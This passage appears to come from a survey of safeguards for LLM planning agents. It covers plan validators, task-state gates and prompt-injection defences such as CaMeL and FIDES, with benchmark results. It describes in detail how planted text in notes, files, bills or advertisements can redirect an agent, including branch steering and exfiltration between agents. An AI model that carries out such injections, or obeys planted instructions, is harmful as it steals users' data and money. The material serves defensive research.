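*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a household planner that retrieves example plans and checks each new plan before carrying it out. The check is about 250 lines of ordinary code and calls no language model. If a plan calls for picking up the potato before opening the fridge, the code rejects it and returns the reason, and the planner rewrites only the rest of that sub-goal.

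The checker blocked 206 impossible actions across four models and 38 tasks. For a planner with no other safeguards, it raised the share of steps that the simulator accepted by 10.7 percentage points. The gains for more structured planners were smaller and could be due to chance. On a separate benchmark, the checker made plans shorter but no more likely to achieve the goal. It checks only whether an action is possible, so it could let the agent put a potato in the fridge when the user wanted it hot.

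### Verifying a whole plan

Some rules concern the order of actions rather than any single action. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline whose agents may cancel a booking only within 24 hours and only after confirming that the passenger has not flown. One plan looks up the booking, checks its age and cancels it. Every step is possible, but the plan never checks whether the passenger has flown, so Soteria rejects it before the agent calls any tool.

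Soteria requires the planner to write its plan in a small programming language with explicit branches. An automated prover then checks that every tool call has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every route through it complies with the policy. If the proof fails, the planner gets the reason and up to eight attempts to repair the plan. During the task, a separate monitor checks each call again, because the agent may depart from its plan.

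Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of 50 airline tasks without breaking a rule, compared with 56% for the best alternative. In tests with GPT-5.4-mini, verifying plans cut violations from 13 to 10, and adding the monitor cut them to zero, which suggests that the monitor was responsible for most of the improvement in compliance. Verification is still useful for rules that require a later action, such as rereading a file after writing it. A monitor can block forbidden actions but can't make the agent reread the file, whereas the prover can reject a plan that omits this step.

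Following the rules could also mean finishing fewer tasks. With no safeguards, Opus completed 30.2% of a set of long file and document tasks, but only 11.6% of them without a violation. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%, all without violations.

### Correcting the first invalid step

A simulator can also improve an agent's plans without being present when the agent acts. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, introduced localized in-context learning, or L-ICL. A model attempts a set of training problems, and a simulator finds the first impossible step in each plan. Later errors may only be consequences of that one, so L-ICL ignores them. It adds the correct answer for the failed step to the prompt as a short example. If the model walked through a wall at position (3, 4), the example might be:

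```
get_applicable_actions((3, 4))
['move_north', 'move_south']
```

Kumar and Cohen compared this with retrieving complete solutions to similar problems. DeepSeek V3, a model from 2024, had to find a path between two rooms on an 8 × 8 grid. It solved 9% of problems when given 20,000 characters of retrieved solutions, and 89% when given about 2,000 characters of corrections from 60 training problems. A complete solution shows a route that worked, but the model still has to infer which moves the walls block.

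The two prompts also differed in format. L-ICL's structured prompt reached 33% before it contained any corrections, so the corrections account for 56 points of the difference. L-ICL gives no guarantee about a new plan, since nothing checks it. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 46% of plans were valid but only 20% reached the goal. A team could use L-ICL to reduce invalid proposals and keep a validator to catch the rest.

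### Enforcing the state of a task

An agent may also make mistakes by losing track of what it has already done. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, simulated long office projects in which a user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and sometimes mentions a finished one again. A program outside the prompt records whether each step is to do, blocked, done or cancelled. It marks a step as done only when it receives proof that the step ran, not when the agent says it has finished.

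They compared four ways to use this record with Qwen3-235B. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent carried out every requested step correctly and did nothing else.

| What the agent gets | Success without reasoning | Success with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% |
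| The instruction, plus a gate that refuses wrong steps | 98% | 95% |

Without reasoning, the model did not always act on accurate information in its prompt. In one run, the agent repeated a step that the checklist marked as done. Letting the model reason each turn removed much of the difference, and the last two rows no longer differed significantly.

Enforcement worked less well when the gate had to interpret language. The gate uses a model to match each request to a step, and its success rate on 64 projects fell from 100% to 78% when another model reworded the requests. On PM-Bench, where agents have to recognise from free text when a task is due, a gate that relied on such judgements lowered a smaller model's score from 0.63 to 0.55. It refused about 22 of the model's choices per run, 17 of which were correct.

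### When the checker's own information is wrong

Each method depends on a description of the domain that someone has to supply:

| Method | What it needs | Possible result of an error |
|---|---|---|
| AMV-Guard | The premises of each action, the reliability and cost of each check, and the cost of mistakes | The gate skips a necessary check |
| Plan validator | Preconditions, effects and the current state | An impossible action passes, or a possible one doesn't |
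| Soteria | Tool descriptions and policy rules | The prover approves a forbidden plan |
| L-ICL | A simulator or other source of corrections during training | The prompt teaches a wrong move |
| Enforced task state | The steps, their order, any changes, and proof of completion | The gate refuses work that is still due |

Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for refunds above €200, but the search returns last year's policy, which set the limit at €500. A validator that takes its rules from this document will allow a €300 refund without a manager's approval. The check is no more reliable than the retrieved text, but passing it may give people more confidence in the plan.

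Retrieved domain descriptions have gaps. *UniDomain* (2025) presents a robot planner that retrieves a description of possible actions. In 33.3% of the planner's planning failures, that description lacked something the task needed. Having a model write the description is also risky. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a benchmark in which models usually wrote PDDL with correct syntax, but its meaning was right only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. Newer models may do better.

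The damage depends on the type of error. Bui and colleagues found that randomly deleting rules from SAGE's checker weakened it gradually, because each missing rule only stops it from catching certain mistakes. They also recovered 14 of 16 rules from records of which actions had worked, so a checker need not rely on documents alone. L-ICL partly tolerated errors, though the share of valid plans on a maze task fell from 57% to 36% when half the corrections were wrong.

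Errors in an enforced record were much more harmful. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted their gate's record about twice per project, success fell from 98% to 41%. A single unfinished step wrongly marked as done was enough to make a project fail, because the gate then blocked the agent from doing it.

These experiments introduced the errors directly. None of them had a checker retrieve an outdated or planted rule from a store, so they don't show how often that would happen or how many bad plans would then pass the check.

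People can catch some errors before the rules take effect. He et al. had a model draft Soteria's rules from each policy document, then compared the drafts with the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark, and they still found wrong and missing rules when they later audited the results. Soteria can also detect some errors during a task. It stops if a tool's result contradicts the tool's description, because proofs based on that description are no longer reliable. This check would not catch an outdated refund limit, because the payment tool would still work as described.

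## Restricting what retrieved text can change in a plan

Filters and action checks both rely on recognising a problem, either in the text or in the action. Other designs limit what bad text can affect when it gets through. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six of these designs, based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action.

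| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, unless it is in the user's request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything | Change what goes into a call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
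| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads untrusted text | Change the value that the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and reading models | Change values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The system drops the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the prompt is dropped |

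Suppose a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to their boss. Under plan-then-execute, the agent commits to reading the calendar and then sending one email to the boss. Text planted in a calendar entry can't add a second email or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email.

### CaMeL on one request

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns and tracks where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts. In an invented example that illustrates them, a user asks the agent to send a budget report to the client whose address is in the meeting notes.

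The planning model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but neither file. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, simplified here:

```
notes   = read_file("meeting-notes.txt")
address = ask_reader("Find the client's email address", notes)
report  = read_file("budget.pdf")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. At the second line it passes the notes to the reading model, which has no tools and can only return an address. The interpreter stores that address in a variable without showing it to the planning model. It also gives each value a label that records its sources and permitted readers:

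| Value | Which model sees it | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `notes` | Reading model | A shared file that outsiders can edit | Everyone at the meeting |
| `address` | Reading model | The same shared file | Everyone at the meeting |
| `report` | Neither | The company's own files | The finance team and the client |

Before the email is sent, the interpreter passes the call and its labels to a policy, a short function that allows or denies the call. Suppose the policy allows an attachment to go only to its permitted readers. An attacker might add a line to the notes telling the agent to email the company's passwords, but the program has no step that does this, so the passwords aren't sent. If the attacker instead replaces the client's address with their own, the reading model may well return the attacker's address. The program then tries to send the report there, and the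 policy denies the call because the attacker is not a permitted reader.

Separating the two models would not have stopped this second attack, which is why CaMeL adds labels. But the policy would also stop the email if the client had changed address and nobody had updated the list. Nikolaou and colleagues give a stricter example, in which the recipient of a direct message must come from a trusted source. That rule would block this email even if the notes were correct.

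### Tasks lost to the protection

CaMeL blocks nearly every attack in AgentDojo. In its published results, which *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces, none of 963 attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one of 963 succeeded with o4-mini. Task completion varied far more. In the travel environment, o4-mini completed 74.3% of tasks and Gemini completed 1.4%, perhaps because some models are much worse at writing a program for data they can't see. Completion rates in the other three environments ranged from 48.6% to 81.4%.

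Those figures lack an undefended baseline. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) measured the loss directly on AssetOpsBench, where one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. Running every agent under CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

That result was without any policies switched on. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with and without policies. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs without policies and 18 with them. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 34 without policies and 18 with them. Across both models, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded without policies, and none of 588 did with them. The policies therefore cut the number of completed runs by almost half to stop a small number of attacks,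 though each of those attacks might have stolen a payment.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on all of AgentDojo and found an even larger loss of usefulness. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. A less strict system that chooses each tool call after seeing the previous result completed 59. The rerun used an adapted version of CaMeL's code, which may account for some of the loss.

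The benefit is also getting harder to measure. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran a multi-agent version of AgentDojo without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. They caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might still work.

### Information-flow control

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, an older method from computer security. Each value carries a record of who could have written it, $W$, and who may read it, $R$. When a program combines two values $x$ and $y$, the result has the labels

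$$W(xy) = W(x) \cup W(y), \qquad R(xy) = R(x) \cap R(y).$$

When two texts are combined, anyone who could have altered either one could have altered the result, and only people allowed to read both may read it. If Ann and Ben may read the notes, and Ben and Cara may read the report, only Ben may read a summary of the two.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) applies this to an agent that plans one step at a time. Its system, FIDES, hides any untrusted tool result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can query a separate model about the contents or open the variable itself. If it opens the variable, the planner's whole context counts as untrusted, and the policies then block most consequential actions.

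The next table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed without an attack, and the number of attacks that succeeded in separate runs. The attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly.

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
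| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Hiding untrusted text let agents complete some of the tasks that the policies had prevented, except in the travel environment, where GPT-4o often misused the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES had a completion rate 16 points higher than the ordinary planner under the same policies.

Labels protect only the flows that the system tracks, and Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL misses some. In a simplified case, a variable starts as "true", and the program changes it to "false" only if the user's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, that line never runs, so the variable keeps its public label even though it now reveals the balance. Their own system has a machine-checked proof that rules out leaks of this kind. CaMeLoT addresses a different limitation, which is that CaMeL checks each call only as it happens. CaMeLoT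 also checks the whole program beforehand for missing or misplaced steps, much as Soteria does.

### When the retrieved text should shape the plan

These designs work best when the planner can determine the steps without reading the retrieved text, but retrieval-augmented planning exists because the planner often can't. Suppose a user asks an agent to refund an order according to company policy, and the policy document requires a manager's approval above €200. A planner that hasn't read the document may write a program that looks up the order, checks whether it qualifies and sends the money. The reading model could find the approval rule, but the program would have no step for asking a manager.

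A planner can get around this restriction by writing a program that follows whatever instructions the retrieved text contains. In Garby and colleagues' tests, one banking task required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner wrote a loop with a case for each tool, so the file's contents could determine which tools were called. With policies switched off, an attack succeeded this way in two runs.

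AgentDojo has few tasks that expose this conflict. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 of its 97 tasks as needing a plan that changes along the way. Costa and colleagues' classification implies about 20, because it includes any task in which the right calls or the final answer depend on what the agent reads. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 60 tasks that each require replanning and include a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in first. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack, with the attack success rate in brackets. The DRIFT defence makes an initial plan but can approve some departures from it.

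| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (37.8%) | 51.7% (20.6%) | 60.0% (11.9%) |
| DRIFT | 30.0% (0.8%) | 36.7% (1.1%) | 33.3% (3.1%) |
| CaMeL | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

CaMeL's score of zero follows almost directly from how Li and colleagues chose the tasks, so it is weak evidence of how CaMeL performs on ordinary work. But when an agent looks up procedures to follow, its work is more like these tasks than like AgentDojo's.

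*Kairos* (2026) presents a less restrictive defence, which blocks the effect of an injected instruction and tells the agent to continue with the user's request. On the same benchmark, the agent completed 51.7% of tasks with the defence and 53.3% without it, and attack success fell from 37.8% to 1.7%. When an attack was present, however, the defended agent completed 37.1% of tasks, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent.

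### Separate stores for procedures and facts

One compromise is to let the planner read procedures from a store that only trusted people can edit, and to send everything else to the reading model. If $x$ is the user's request, $c_{\text{proc}}$ the retrieved procedures and $v_1, \dots, v_t$ the values extracted from untrusted text so far, then

$$p \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, c_{\text{proc}}), \qquad a_t = p_t(v_1, \dots, v_t).$$

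The plan $p$ depends on the request and the procedures. Untrusted values only fill in the steps it already contains or select among them. In the refund example, the planner reads the company policy and includes the approval step, while the customer's emails go to the reading model.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this idea. Its planner controls a desktop computer without seeing the screen. The researchers put common routines in the planner's prompt, such as how to deal with cookie banners or recover from a failed click, and had it write branches for situations that might arise. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The system retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld. The routines were fixed text, so the experiment doesn't show how well a planner would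 do with retrieved procedures.

A trusted store also excludes much of what makes retrieval useful, including public skills and how-to pages. For coding agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having the reading model convert outside documentation into a strict list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. This conversion would probably remove an attack, but it would also remove the explanations and examples.

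The store must also stay free of untrusted text, which is difficult if agents write to it. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated a similar problem with three agents running CaMeL. The first agent fetched job applicants' details from a database that contained a planted instruction. The second put a summary of them into its message to the third, which treated the whole message as coming from its user and emailed the details to the attacker. To prevent this, the researchers sent instructions and data through separate channels and had the interpreter reject any instruction built from a tool's output. An agent that saves a lesson or skill without its labels would create the same vulnerability, but the attack would take effect later, when the entry is retrieved. Even if the store contains only trusted procedures, some may be out of date.

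### Choosing from a fixed list

Another compromise allows untrusted text to change the plan, but only by selecting an option that the planner has already written. Suppose a user asks FIDES to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The plan depends only on whether there is a request, so the reading model must return true or false. An answer chosen from $n$ options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits of information, which is one bit for true or false and two bits for a list of four, too little to convey a new instruction. Costa and colleagues left this restriction out of their evaluation, so its effect on task success is unknown.

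An attacker who controls only one choice in a plan can still do a lot of damage. If the options for a refund are "pay", "ask a manager" and "refuse", the attacker only needs to make the model that reads the retrieved text choose "pay". Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner. The plan already had a branch for dismissing cookie banners, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. A fixed list of options is therefore safe only if choosing any of them wrongly would be acceptable, or if the dangerous ones require further evidence.

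Garby and colleagues let the planner decide in advance which untrusted values a sensitive action may use, a method they call endorsement. Their agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. With the two other models they tested, removing endorsement reduced the number of completed runs from 36 to 30 and from 31 to 26. With endorsement, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

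### Asking a person to approve changes

An agent could also show the user any step it added to the plan because of retrieved text, along with the text's source. In the refund example, the user might see "New step: ask a manager to approve, from the refund policy, last edited by Finance". This would interrupt the user less often than asking them to approve every action.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions, and that some harmful changes are hard to see. For example, a hijacked coding agent can add a line of code that needs a malicious package, then leave the developer to install the package when the program fails to run. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues do not measure how often reviewers miss these problems. AgentDyn doesn't either, because Li and colleagues told the agents not to ask for confirmation. Without that instruction, agents often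 stopped to ask and never finished. If a person had been available to answer, the agents might therefore have completed some of the tasks they failed under the stricter defences.

### A false fact inside a permitted action

Even a plan that nobody can alter may use a wrong value. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states formally that, in the dual-LLM design, an injection cannot add a call but can make an answer wrong, which the plan then uses.

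Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an electricity bill stored in a file. The plan is to read the file, extract the account number and amount, and make one payment. An attacker has replaced the bill with one that lists the attacker's account number. The reading model extracts that number accurately, and the program makes one payment, as planned. A policy that rejects account numbers taken from bills would stop this payment, but it would also block payment of genuine bills.

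In both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the agent would have blocked the attacks, but it also couldn't have paid the real bill. The CaMeL paper reports the same case in its evaluation and places it outside the threats CaMeL addresses.

Allowing payments only to saved accounts would prevent this theft but wouldn't catch a false amount. If the bill lists €987 when the user owes €98.70, whether deliberately or through a typing error, the agent will pay the right company ten times too much. To catch the false amount, the agent has to verify it separately, as AMV-Guard does with an action's premises.
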